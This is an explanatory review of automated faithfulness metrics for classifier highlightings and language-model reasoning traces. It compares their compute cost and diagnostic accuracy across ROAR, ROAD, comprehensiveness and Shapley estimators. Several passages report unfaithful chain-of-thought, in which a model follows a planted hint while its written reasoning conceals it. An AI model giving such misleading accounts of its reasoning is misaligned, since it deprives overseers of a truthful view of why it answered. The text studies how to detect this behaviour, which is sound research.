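# Cost and accuracy of automated metrics for model explanations and reasoning traces

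## What do faithfulness metrics measure, and what do cost and accuracy mean for them?

A faithfulness metric is an automated test of whether an explanation of a language model's output reflects what produced that output. Early metrics dealt with text classifiers, whose explanations mark the input words that mattered most. Researchers later built others for large language models, which often write out their reasoning in prose before they answer. The amount of computation required varies enormously. Some metrics need a single run of the model, others need thousands of sampled continuations, and a few need a separate round of training for every sentence tested. Comparing them requires a common measure of computation and a standard for what counts as a correct verdict, though the standard is much harder to define.

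These metrics evaluate two kinds of object, and the simpler is a highlighting of input words. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, give the example of a film-review classifier and the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". A highlighting gives each word a score for how much it pushed the classifier towards "positive", and this set of scores is called an attribution. Four standard methods produced four different highlightings of the sentence. Two faithfulness metrics then ranked the highlightings, and the one that each metric ranked first was ranked last by the other.

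The other object is a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a model writes between the question and its final answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) compare two steps that read almost the same in a trace on a competition geometry problem. In the first, the model writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup. In the later one, it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. They sampled many complete continuations (rollouts) from points along the trace and found that the first step did not change the model's chance of reaching the trace's final answer, while the later one raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

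### Faithful, plausible, correct

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two qualities that many earlier papers had conflated: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They imagine a highlighter that marks random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it because sensible-looking highlights would indicate a correct answer, even though none of the highlights would explain how the model reached that answer.

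Fluent prose makes the confusion easier. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure in which someone adds a misleading hint to the question and the model switches its answer to match, but the written reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. A reader who saw only the trace would have no reason to suspect that the hint had changed the answer.

Faithfulness is also distinct from the correctness of the answer. A trace can openly show the mistake that led to a wrong answer, or conceal how the model reached a right one. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had experts label traces from four models as faithful or unfaithful. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, counted the released labels and found that 107 of the 789 traces with correct answers (14%) were unfaithful, compared with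 233 of the 514 with wrong answers (45%). The original paper reports higher rates, 23% and 52%, but the pattern is the same. Hundreds of traces are therefore unfaithful with a correct answer or faithful with a wrong one, but unfaithfulness is so much more common with wrong answers that a metric that only detects wrong answers will appear to detect unfaithfulness.

### Units of cost

The usual unit of compute is the forward pass, one run of a text through the model to obtain its output probabilities. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, studied leave-one-out scoring, which removes each passage of a model's input in turn and records how much less likely the original response becomes. For |C| passages, this takes |C| + 1 forward passes, one for the full text and one for each removal. This count is convenient because it doesn't depend on hardware, but a pass over 50 tokens (words or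 word fragments) counts the same as a pass over 50,000. Counting the tokens read accounts for this difference. Liu and colleagues use the rule of thumb that a model with P parameters needs about 2PT arithmetic operations to read T tokens.

Generated tokens need to be counted separately from prompt tokens, because a model usually takes far longer to write a token than to read one. Anwar and Keshvadi (2026), in *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture*, explain why. A model reads all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, at a speed limited by how fast the processor can do arithmetic. It writes one token at a time, and the processor must fetch the model's weights from memory again for each one, so memory bandwidth limits the writing speed.

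*A Task Decomposition and Planning Framework for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) approximates how long a model with P parameters takes to read and write tokens. For a single text, reading s tokens takes about 2sP/F seconds, where F is the number of operations the processor performs per second. Writing each token takes about 2P/B seconds, where B is the number of bytes the processor can move per second and each parameter occupies two bytes. With round figures for illustration, if a model has 8 billion parameters and its processor performs 100 trillion operations and moves 300 billion bytes per second, reading 1,000 tokens takes about 0.16 seconds and writing 1,000 tokens takes about 53 seconds, over 300 times as long.

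That ratio applies to one text at a time, but metrics that sample rollouts usually run several at once. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares batching to a single warehouse trip that fills many orders, because the processor fetches the weights once per step and uses them for every sequence in the batch. Generating fifty rollouts in parallel can therefore take little longer than generating one. Under the approximations above, larger batches stop improving throughput at F/B sequences, about 333 here, because arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, though in practice memory often runs out before then.

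Some tests also require counting training runs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes a family of measures that make the model unlearn the content of a single reasoning step and then check whether its answer changes. Counting only forward passes would miss part of this computation, since training also has to compute and apply changes to the weights.

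Cost can also be measured in wall-clock time, which is what the person waiting cares about but is the measure that transfers least well between setups. Anwar and Keshvadi ran the same model on the same type of graphics card under two popular serving programs with default settings, and the median wait for a first token differed by a factor of up to 64. Matching one scheduling option removed 30 to 67% of the latency gap, depending on conditions. A claim that one metric runs ten times faster than another therefore means little unless both ran on the same software with the same settings.

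### Reusing a shared prefix

Much of the text that models read in these tests is repeated, and much of that rereading is avoidable. As a model reads, it computes two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. Serving software stores them in the KV cache. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two texts with the same opening have identical entries for that opening, and the software can compute them once. *SGLang* (2023) introduced a way to do this automatically across requests. As *Mirage* (2026) points out, the match must be exact and start at the first token, so if one early word changes, the model has to reread everything after it.

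How much computation a metric can reuse depends on where it changes the text. A test that cuts a trace short after step 10 can reuse everything up to the cut, while one that rewrites step 10 can reuse steps 1 to 9 but must process the rest again. Leave-one-out scoring falls in between because its removals are spread evenly over the text. Liu and colleagues calculate that reuse saves about half of the arithmetic in this case. The scores stay the same apart from rounding, so reuse does not reduce accuracy.

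Fifty rollouts from one point can reuse the stored computation for everything before that point, but the model must still generate each continuation separately. Sharing the prefix also saves memory. Anwar and Keshvadi calculate that a 24-gigabyte card holding an 8-billion-parameter model has room for at most 15 separate requests of 4,096 tokens each. If 90% of each request is a common prefix, the limit rises to 139. This allows larger batches, in which each fetch of the model's weights serves more requests, so the average time per rollout falls. A test that retrains the model cannot reuse computation stored before the retraining, because those keys and values were computed with the old weights.

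### Accuracy when nobody knows the true reasons

An accurate metric gives faithful explanations high scores and unfaithful ones low scores. Checking a metric's accuracy requires knowing which explanations are faithful, but nobody can observe a model's reasons directly, which is why the metric is needed in the first place.

Jacovi and Goldberg argued against using human judgments to evaluate faithfulness, because people would already have to understand the model to make them, so human ratings can measure only plausibility. Shen and colleagues later had two annotators look for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps. The annotators agreed closely, with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, ranging from 0.81 to 0.97 across subject areas. This agreement shows that two trained readers applied a guideline consistently, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the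 guideline could still track something other than faithfulness.

Angdembay and colleagues tested a metric that removes each step of a trace and measures how much the probability of the answer changes. Given one trace that humans had labeled faithful and one they had labeled unfaithful, the metric scored the unfaithful one as more faithful about 65% of the time. They suggest that a model that really solved the problem can rederive the answer without the missing step, so its trace looks dispensable. If so, the metric is wrong. But someone who shares Jacovi and Goldberg's doubts could blame the labels instead, and the comparison alone can't show which explanation is right.

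Researchers mostly rely on three substitutes for the missing truth. The first is to build pairs of explanations in which one is very probably more faithful than the other, and to count how often the metric agrees. Chan and colleagues call the result diagnosticity. For a metric F and two explanations u and v of the same output,

D(F) = P(F prefers u over v | u is more faithful than v).

In practice, D(F) is estimated as the fraction of constructed pairs that F orders correctly. Chan and colleagues paired highlightings from established methods with highlightings made of random scores. They also proved that if each pair's assumed order has a probability of less than ε of being wrong, the estimate is within ε of the true diagnosticity. They assume that ε is small and do not measure it, though random highlightings seem unlikely to be the more faithful ones often.

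A coin flip scores 0.5, but a metric can score far below that without preferring noise to the real highlighting, because ties count as failures. Metrics that return only "faithful" or "unfaithful" tie very often. The more serious limitation is that telling a real highlighting from noise is easy, so a metric could do it every time and still be useless for choosing between two reasonable methods.

Agreement with a reference metric is the second substitute. The researcher treats a compute-intensive measurement as the standard and checks how closely a proxy metric that needs less compute reproduces it. Liu and colleagues used leave-one-out scores from models of about 70 billion parameters as the reference, and tested whether less compute-intensive methods found the same few influential passages. The procedure is simple and requires no assumptions about the model's true reasons. However, a proxy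 that matches the reference perfectly also reproduces all its errors, so it can still be wrong about faithfulness.

The third is a known intervention, in which the researcher changes something in the model or its input and so knows part of the reason for the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edit a model's stored facts so that the capital of France is Berlin in one version and London in another. Both versions should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons, so an explanation that cites Berlin is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. The diagnosticity formula can be applied to the resulting pairs of explanations. This is a harder test than random scores because both explanations read equally well.

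This method works only if the edit succeeds. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the edited model predicted the text of the supposedly faithful explanation better than that of its rival. It nearly always did on simple fact-checking questions, but less than half the time on a set of analogy questions, so diagnosticity scores from that set deserve little weight.

### The noise ceiling

Reference metrics that rely on sampling bring a further complication, since the standard itself is uncertain. Du and colleagues estimated the effect of each step from 50 rollouts per point in the trace. By their calculation, comparing two neighbouring points with 50 rollouts each can reliably detect only a change of about 0.28 in the probability of the answer, in the worst case. Detecting a change of 0.1 would take about 392 rollouts per point. (They recover much of the lost precision by pooling stretches of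 the trace over which the probability stays level.)

Some of the labels will therefore be wrong by chance, so even a predictor that gave the true effect of every step would not always match them. The noise ceiling is the best score any predictor could reach against such labels. Du and colleagues estimate it by splitting the rollouts in half and scoring the estimates from one half against labels from the other. On traces that end in a wrong answer, their trained predictors scored 0.28 to 0.30 at finding the influential steps, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The ceiling was about 0.6, so the predictors got roughly half the score they could have reached. More rollouts would raise the ceiling but take more compute, and they would not help if the reference measures the wrong thing.

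### One trace or a whole dataset

Chan and colleagues say faithfulness metrics are mainly used to compare explanation methods by their average score over a dataset and to spot individual explanations that are unfaithful. A metric can be good at one and bad at the other. If its score for each trace is off by a random amount, typically 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, it is close to useless for judging a single trace, but averaging over 900 traces shrinks the error to about 0.01 if the errors are independent. A metric that scores every trace exactly 0.2 too high ranks individual traces perfectly, but its average stays 0.2 too high however many traces are included.

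Diagnosticity compares two explanations of the same output, so it doesn't show which situation applies. Someone checking a deployed model has one trace and needs to know whether its score is low enough to worry about. AUROC is a closer measure for that purpose. It is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen unfaithful trace as more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one, where the two may answer different questions. Chance is again 0.5.

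Even an AUROC can mislead when it pools different kinds of cases. On Shen and colleagues' traces, Angdembay and colleagues found that predicting unfaithfulness only from whether the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 0.696. The best purpose-built metric reached 0.651, and only after they reversed its direction. Among traces with wrong answers, which include 69% of the unfaithful ones, none of these metrics did detectably better than chance. A language model prompted to act as a judge did better on those traces, with an AUROC of 0.679. A purpose-built metric might still track a model's overall rate of unfaithfulness if the share of wrong answers held steady, but it would give almost no information about whether the reasoning behind a particular wrong answer was faithful.

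## Do costlier metrics judge highlighted words better?

Metrics that use more computation have so far been little more accurate at judging highlighted words in a text classifier. Chan and colleagues were the first to plot faithfulness metrics by accuracy and computation. They recommended two metrics that need 5 forward passes per text over two that need 87 on average, but their test was easy. Other researchers argue that such metrics are misleading unless someone retrains the model after every deletion, which takes far more computation than 87 forward passes.

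### Six metrics

All six metrics delete words according to the highlighting and record how the classifier's output changes. Two of them consider only changes in the predicted class. The single-token flip deletes the highest-scoring word and returns 1 if the class changes and 0 otherwise. The fraction-of-tokens flip deletes words, highest-scoring first, until the class changes, and returns the share of the text deleted. A small share counts as a sign of faithfulness, and the score is 1 if the class never changes.

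Comprehensiveness works with probabilities instead. It deletes the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words in turn and averages the drops in the probability of the class the model originally predicted:

COMP = (1/5) × Σ [p(x) − p(x without its top q%)], for q = 1, 5, 10, 20, 50.

In an example with invented probabilities, a model gives the nine-word review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" a 0.95 chance of being positive. A highlighting ranks "amazingly" as the most important word, followed by "well", "understands", "medium" and "story". If fractions of a word round up, deleting the top 1, 5 or 10% of words removes only "amazingly", and the probability falls to 0.85. Deleting the top 20% also removes "well", and the probability falls to 0.65. Deleting the top 50% leaves "A cop that the", with a probability of 0.45. The drops are 0.10 three times, then 0.30 and 0.50, so comprehensiveness,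 which is their average, is 0.22. A random highlighting that ranks "that" and "A" first might score 0.03.

Sufficiency uses the same five cuts but keeps the top words and deletes the rest. If the highlighted words are enough for the prediction, the probability hardly drops, so a low score is good.

Correlation and monotonicity each need one pass per word. Correlation deletes one word at a time, keeping all the others, to test whether deleting higher-scoring words results in lower probabilities. Its score is the Pearson correlation between the word scores and the resulting probabilities, with the sign reversed. Monotonicity starts from an empty text, adds words one by one from least to most important, and correlates each word's score with the probability after that word is added.

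### Accuracy against cost

Chan and colleagues estimated each metric's diagnosticity, which is the share of pairs in which the metric prefers the explanation assumed to be more faithful. They built 8,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and model. For each pair, they drew a text and one of six attribution methods at random, then paired the method's highlighting with highlighting that gave every word a random score between 0 and 1.

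One of the six methods was LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of the text. Another was word omission, which scores a word by how far the probability drops without it. The other four were versions of saliency maps and integrated gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's numerical representation. The texts were single sentences from film reviews (SST), full film reviews (IMDB) and news articles (AG). These are the averages over the three datasets for BERT, an early transformer model:

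| Metric | Diagnosticity | Forward passes per text |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 87.1 |
| Fraction-of-tokens flip | 67.6% | 39.4 |
| Correlation | 66.9% | 87.1 |
| Single-token flip | 8.1% | 1 |

With 8,000 pairs, the sampling error on each dataset is about half a percentage point, so comprehensiveness leads by more than chance would explain, but the gap between sufficiency and monotonicity could be noise. The ranking is also less certain than the BERT averages suggest. On the other model, a small convolutional network, the top three metrics scored 75.5, 75.1 and 74.9%, and monotonicity came first in three of the six combinations of dataset and model. Its largest lead over comprehensiveness was 3.6 points, on full film reviews, where it needed 193 passes and comprehensiveness needed 5.

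The difference in compute is much larger for longer texts. Correlation needs about 20 passes on an SST sentence and 193 on an IMDB review, while comprehensiveness needs 5 on both. The gap is even wider in tokens. Correlation requires processing 20 × 19 = 380 tokens for a 20-token sentence and 193 × 192, or about 37,000, for a 193-token review, compared with about 800 for comprehensiveness on the same review.

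### An easy test with some free points

Even the best metric in the table misjudged almost a quarter of the pairs, although one highlighting in each pair was pure noise. Some of the attribution methods also resemble the metrics used to judge them. Word omission gives word i the score uᵢ = p(x) − p(x without i). The correlation metric compares that score with p(x without i), which equals p(x) − uᵢ. The two are perfectly linearly related, so word omission always gets the maximum score, whatever the model's reasons were. About one pair in six uses word omission, so roughly 17 of correlation's 66.9 points are guaranteed. On the remaining pairs, the correlation metric was right about 60% of the time.

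Comprehensiveness has a milder version of the problem. Word omission ranks first the word whose deletion hurts the prediction most, so no other method can score higher when only one word is deleted. LIME also finds important words by deleting words, so the results partly reflect deletion-based metrics giving higher scores to deletion-based methods.

The single-token flip's 8.1% is misleading in the opposite direction. Deleting one word rarely changes the class, and Chan and colleagues cite earlier work that puts the rate at 14% or less even for good attribution methods. Most pairs therefore end in a tie, which counts as a failure. If the random highlighting won 2% of the pairs, for example, the metric would be right in four of every five pairs that didn't tie. It would still be a poor choice, because it can't separate the two highlightings for most texts.

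Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, repeated the comparison with five attribution methods, none of which works by deleting words. Average diagnosticity fell to 0.394 for comprehensiveness and 0.349 for sufficiency, both below the 0.5 expected by chance. On SST, where both studies used BERT, comprehensiveness scored 0.409, compared with 0.754 in the original study. The lack of deletion-based methods may explain part of the drop. Zhao and Aletras also used normalized versions of the metrics that count any rise in probability as zero, which can create ties. Neither paper separates these causes, but when a metric's diagnosticity varies this much with the choice of methods, a plot can't represent its accuracy with a single value.

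Their own proposal, soft perturbation, addresses a different weakness. Comprehensiveness treats all words above a cutoff alike, so two highlightings that pick the same top words in a different order get the same score. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and soft comprehensiveness sets each number to zero with a probability equal to the word's importance score. A word with a score of 0.9 therefore loses about nine tenths of its numbers. Soft sufficiency instead keeps each number with that probability. As defined, each soft metric needs one altered text, while the ordinary version needs five.

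Diagnosticity rose to 0.529 for soft comprehensiveness and 0.462 for soft sufficiency. The soft metrics therefore did better while processing fewer texts, though not by enough to be useful for judging a single highlighting. The gains were also uneven, with soft sufficiency scoring 0.294 on news articles, down from 0.385.

The amount of damage also depends on how large the scores are overall, not only on which words they favour. Zhao and Aletras describe a news article in which integrated gradients gave nearly equal scores to every word. This highlighting got 0.997 on soft comprehensiveness, against 0.003 for a random one, and 0.962 on soft sufficiency, against 0.315. A nearly flat highlighting contains almost no information about which words mattered. But if its scores were all high, soft comprehensiveness would erase nearly the whole text and soft sufficiency would keep nearly all of it,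 so the highlighting would get excellent results on both.

### Retraining after every deletion

All of these metrics feed the model texts like "A cop that the", which are unlike anything in its training data. The probability may drop because an important word is missing or because the remaining text is strange. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large the second effect can be for image classifiers. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on ordinary photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A network trained from scratch on the damaged photographs reached 63.5%, so most of the useful information was still there.

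Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The researcher computes a highlighting for every training and test image, replaces the top-scoring pixels with the average colour, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the highlighting found the pixels that matter, the new network should be less accurate than one trained on images with randomly chosen pixels replaced.

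Three standard methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) appeared to work without retraining but did no better than random deletion with it. After retraining with 90% of ImageNet pixels removed, accuracy was 63.5% for random deletion, 66.8% for plain gradients and 68.2% for integrated gradients, so random deletion did more harm than either method. VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients over 15 noisy copies of an image, lowered accuracy to 10.4%.

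Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial dataset in which they knew that only 4 of the 16 features were informative. When they deleted the uninformative features first, accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held steady until they reached the informative ones. This is good evidence that the objection is valid, at least for deletions this crude.

This test takes a lot of computation. Each method needs 5 deletion levels and 5 training runs per level, or 25 runs per dataset. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on 3 datasets and also ran the reverse test, which keeps the top pixels and deletes the others, for a total of 540 altered datasets and 2,700 training runs. Producing the highlightings also takes a lot of computation. One version of integrated gradients averages 15 noisy estimates of 25 steps each, so it needs 375 gradient computations per image,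 or about 480 million for the ImageNet training set.

Few others had enough compute to do this. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compares 8 methods at 5 deletion levels, with 3 runs each. Those 120 runs were too many for ImageNet, so the comparison used CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, applied the test to text and found that it had to be changed. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it", a faithful highlighting might mark only "great". After that word is deleted, a retrained model can learn to use "liked" instead, so its accuracy stays high and the highlighting looks useless. Their version, Recursive ROAR, computes a new highlighting after each round of deletion, so "liked" is deleted next. With nine deletion levels between 0 and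 100% and five random seeds, it takes 45 training runs for each method on each dataset. Slow attribution methods, such as those based on Shapley values, are impractical because the test needs highlightings for the whole dataset.

The results depended heavily on the task and the model. For RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, integrated gradients came first on film reviews but did worse than random on one set of synthetic reasoning questions. Chan and colleagues assumed that a real highlighting is nearly always more faithful than a random one. That looks safe on SST, where gradients and integrated gradients both beat random deletion, but it would be a poor assumption for some other tasks.

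The study also suggests why using one pass per word helped so little. Attribution methods ranked the top 10 to 20% of words fairly well, but their rankings below that were mostly noise. Comprehensiveness makes four of its five cuts within the top 20%, while correlation and monotonicity use most of their passes on the noisy remainder.

The most basic problem with retraining is that the network being tested is no longer the one that produced the explanations. Madsen and colleagues say that the test measures a method's faithfulness for a type of model, not for any particular trained model. This limits its use for someone who wants to check a specific deployed classifier.

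The deletions can also reveal the correct label. If a method highlights "bad" in negative reviews, the word is deleted from those reviews but stays in positive ones, so a retrained model can learn that "bad" means a positive review. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) measured this leak on CIFAR-10 by training a network on only the shapes of the deleted regions. For one highlighting method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network given the full images. ROAR would give that method a poor score because accuracy stayed high, even if the method had found exactly the right pixels.

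### Do the cheaper replacements agree?

Rong and colleagues tried to fix the leak and the cost together. Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. The filled regions are hard to spot, so they reveal less about the shape of the deletion. They also look more natural, which weakens the case for retraining, and ROAD skips it. Rong and colleagues timed the evaluation of one attribution method and compared how the tests ranked eight methods when the most important pixels went first:

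| Test on CIFAR-10 | Time | Rank correlation with ROAR | Rank correlation with retraining on blended images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR (average-colour fill, retraining) | 3,903 s | 1 | 0.68 |
| Blended fill, retraining | 4,686 s | 0.68 | 1 |
| ROAD (blended fill, no retraining) | 33 s | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Average-colour fill, no retraining | 18 s | 0.15 | 0.38 |

ROAD takes less than 1% of ROAR's time. The paper concludes that retraining is unnecessary, which is fair if ROAD is compared with retraining on blended images. Its correlation with ROAR itself is only 0.66. Most of that disagreement seems to come from the new fill, since changing only the fill and still retraining already lowers the correlation to 0.68. Hooker and colleagues were right about crude deletion, since the ranking without retraining or a better fill is almost unrelated to ROAR's (bottom row).

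The new fill sometimes reversed ROAR's rankings. Among four variants of integrated gradients, the SmoothGrad version ranked last under ROAR but first after retraining on blended images. Given the leak, the second ranking is easier to believe, and in that case the 33-second test is more accurate than the 65-minute one.

On Food-101, a set of larger photographs, ROAD still agreed with its retrained counterpart (0.81), but its rankings were less consistent with each other. A good test should rank methods similarly whether it deletes the most or the least important pixels first. ROAD's two rankings had a correlation of −0.03, compared with 0.58 on CIFAR-10. Rong and colleagues point out that the methods' scores on Food-101 were so close that small differences could reorder them, and that the two deletion orders may measure different qualities.

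*Faithfulness Under the Distribution* goes further and fills the gaps with realistic content from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. But a classifier could then base its prediction on details that the generator added. When Rong and colleagues tried an older kind of generator, it drew new patterns on a dog's coat.

Deleted words can't be filled in by averaging their neighbours, as pixels can, so Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, changed the model instead. During fine-tuning, they left half of each batch intact and hid a random share of the words, from none to all, in the other half. Missing words are therefore normal input for the resulting classifier, and it needs no retraining after a deletion. Accuracy on intact text did not fall on any of 16 datasets. Fine-tuning took up to about twice as many passes through the training data,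 but it happens once, whereas Recursive ROAR needs 45 training runs for every attribution method.

On SST, the masked model ranked the three methods that both tests covered in the same order as Recursive ROAR: integrated gradients, then plain gradients, then gradients multiplied by the input. On a set of synthetic reasoning questions, integrated gradients ranked last under Recursive ROAR but first under the masked model. That reversal means little, because the masked model gave the three methods scores of 92 to 98% with overlapping error ranges. The 2023 paper also warns that the comparison is imperfect because Recursive ROAR leaks labels and the two tests examined differently trained models. Two datasets and three methods are too few to establish that rankings stay the same from one test to the other.

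The approach is also less general. It evaluates the model that someone will deploy, but only if they train it this way. Madsen and colleagues developed it for masked language models such as RoBERTa, which already learn to fill in hidden words, and left models that write text from left to right to future work.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; latest version 2026) casts doubt on ROAR as a reference, because ROAR rewards highlighting what is informative in the data, which need not be what the model used. Suppose an image has two pixels and its label depends only on the first. A highlighting that always marks the first pixel, without consulting the model, gets a perfect ROAR score, because removing that pixel destroys all the information about the label. A highlighting that marks the second pixel when the model relies on it scores worse.

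They then blurred existing highlightings. Blurring uses only the highlighting itself, so it can't add information about the model. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 74 of 81 comparisons with one kind of blur and in 76 with another, although many of the differences were small. The scores probably improved because blurred highlightings delete solid patches, which are harder to reconstruct than scattered pixels. On photographs of birds, deleting a random half of the pixels left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while deleting one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%.

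This may explain part of VarGrad's success, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that it tended to remove whole objects while weaker methods removed scattered pixels. Song and colleagues tested only images, so the size of any similar bias in text is unknown. ROAD also showed the bias in images, where the same two kinds of blur improved its scores in 76 and 78 of the 81 comparisons.

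## Why are Shapley-based metrics expensive, and what do approximations lose?

Shapley values use word deletions to produce a highlighting, whereas comprehensiveness and similar metrics use them to test an existing one. The CC-SHAP metric compares the Shapley highlighting for a model's answer with the one for its explanation. Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every subset of the input, which is impractical beyond about 20 words, so researchers estimate them from samples. With small samples, the word rankings can differ greatly between runs. The largest study of this kind replaced Shapley values with two faster methods, which often disagree with each other, and did not report checking either one directly against CC-SHAP.

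### Three words by hand

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's payoff among the players. For a language model, the players are pieces of the input, such as words, and the payoff is a number computed from the output, such as the probability of a class. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, give the value of word i in a text of n words as

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

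The sum runs over every subset S of the other words, |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S) is the payoff when the model sees only those words. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the words in S come before word i. The second is how much the payoff changes when word i is added to S. A word's Shapley value is therefore the average change in payoff it makes when you add the words one at a time in random order.

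Suppose a classifier reads the review "not bad overall" and gives these invented probabilities that it is positive:

| Words the model sees | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| not | 0.38 |
| bad | 0.08 |
| overall | 0.56 |
| not, bad | 0.74 |
| not, overall | 0.44 |
| bad, overall | 0.14 |
| not, bad, overall | 0.80 |

The three words can be added in six orders. Adding "not" before "bad" lowers the probability by 0.12, whether or not "overall" is already there, and adding it after "bad" raises the probability by 0.66. Each case occurs in three of the six orders, so the Shapley value of "not" is (−0.12 + 0.66)/2 = 0.27. "Bad" lowers the probability by 0.42 when it is added before "not" and raises it by 0.36 when it is added after, which averages to −0.03. "Overall" always adds 0.06.

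The three values sum to 0.30, the rise from 0.50 for the empty text to 0.80 for the full one. Shapley values always have this property, called efficiency. Words that contribute equally also get equal values, and words that never change the output get zero.

Leave-one-out scoring needs only four evaluations here, but it gives "not" 0.66, "bad" 0.36 and "overall" 0.06. These scores add up to 1.08, and "bad" looks like a strongly positive word because the method removes it only from a text that still contains "not".

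### A million evaluations for 20 words

The example needed 2³ = 8 evaluations, one per subset. A text of n words needs 2ⁿ, which is 1,048,576 for 20 words and more than a billion for 30. These counts assume that the software stores each result and reuses it. Without storage, applying the formula separately to each word would repeat the same subsets and take about 21 million evaluations for 20 words.

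Storing results also helps when the payoff depends on text that the model samples, because the same subset can give a different payoff each time. Naudot and colleagues show that the scores may then no longer sum to the total, and that reusing one stored result per subset restores this property.

They also describe a shortcut, a sliding window that computes Shapley values among a few neighbouring words at a time while all the others stay visible. For 20 words and windows of three, it needs at most 18 × 8 = 144 evaluations. However, the shortcut can give inaccurate scores, as it does for "not bad overall" with windows of two. In the window "not bad", "bad" gets its correct value of −0.03. In the window "bad overall", "not" is always visible, so "bad" gets 0.36. The average is 0.165, which has the wrong sign, and the three words' scores sum to 0.495 instead of 0.30.

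Sampling is the more common approach. The simplest estimator draws a random order of the n words, adds them one by one, records each word's contribution, and averages over many orders. Each order takes about n evaluations, so m orders take about mn. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which scores pieces of a prompt to decide which to keep, uses 50 orders for about 10 pieces. That takes up to 500 evaluations, about half the 1,024 needed for exact values. With 20 pieces, the same 50 orders would take about 1,000 evaluations, compared with about a million for exact values.

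The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders sampled, so halving it takes four times as many orders. In the example, a single random order gives "not" either −0.12 or 0.66, both 0.39 away from the true value. Averaging over m independent orders gives a typical error of 0.39/√m, or about 0.20 for 4 orders and 0.04 for 100.

Some estimators are more accurate because they run each order both forwards and backwards. If "not" comes before "bad" in one order, it comes after it in the other, so a single pair of orders gives all three words in the example their exact values. The values are exact whenever words interact only in pairs, but combinations of three or more words still leave an error. Reusing results also helps. *SkillShapley* (2026), which scores the steps in written instructions for AI agents, compared estimators that all evaluated the same number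 of distinct subsets. The one that chose its subsets for reuse had lower errors when that number was small.

KernelSHAP, another widely used estimator, scores all the words at once. It evaluates a sample of subsets and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present, and the fitted coefficients are the estimated Shapley values. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026), which used it because exact values for 100 adjectives were out of reach, gives the weight of each subset in the fit as

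π(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. For 20 words, a subset with one word gets almost 50,000 times the weight of a subset with ten. LIME fits the same kind of linear model but usually weights each altered text by how closely it resembles the original, so its coefficients are generally not Shapley values.

### How many samples are enough?

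When an input has few parts, approximations can be checked against exact Shapley values. *SalaMAnder* (2025) scores the mathematical expressions in a chain of thought. With eight expressions, its error fell from 62% with 5 samples to 45% with 15, 12% with 25 and zero with 35. The method samples each subset size separately, and the seven expressions other than the one being scored form at most 35 subsets of any one size, so the error probably reached zero because the method had tried them all. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) scored 20 actions by four simulated agents over five time steps. With 1,000 samples, the estimated and exact scores typically had a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means that two sets of scores are proportional.

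Estimates for ordinary texts are much less reliable. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, couldn't compare them with exact values, which were out of reach, so they ran each estimator five times with different random seeds and compared the runs. These are the results for 500 restaurant reviews from Yelp and a BERT classifier:

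| Estimator | Rank correlation between runs | Shared tokens in the top 5 | Time per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 s |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 s |
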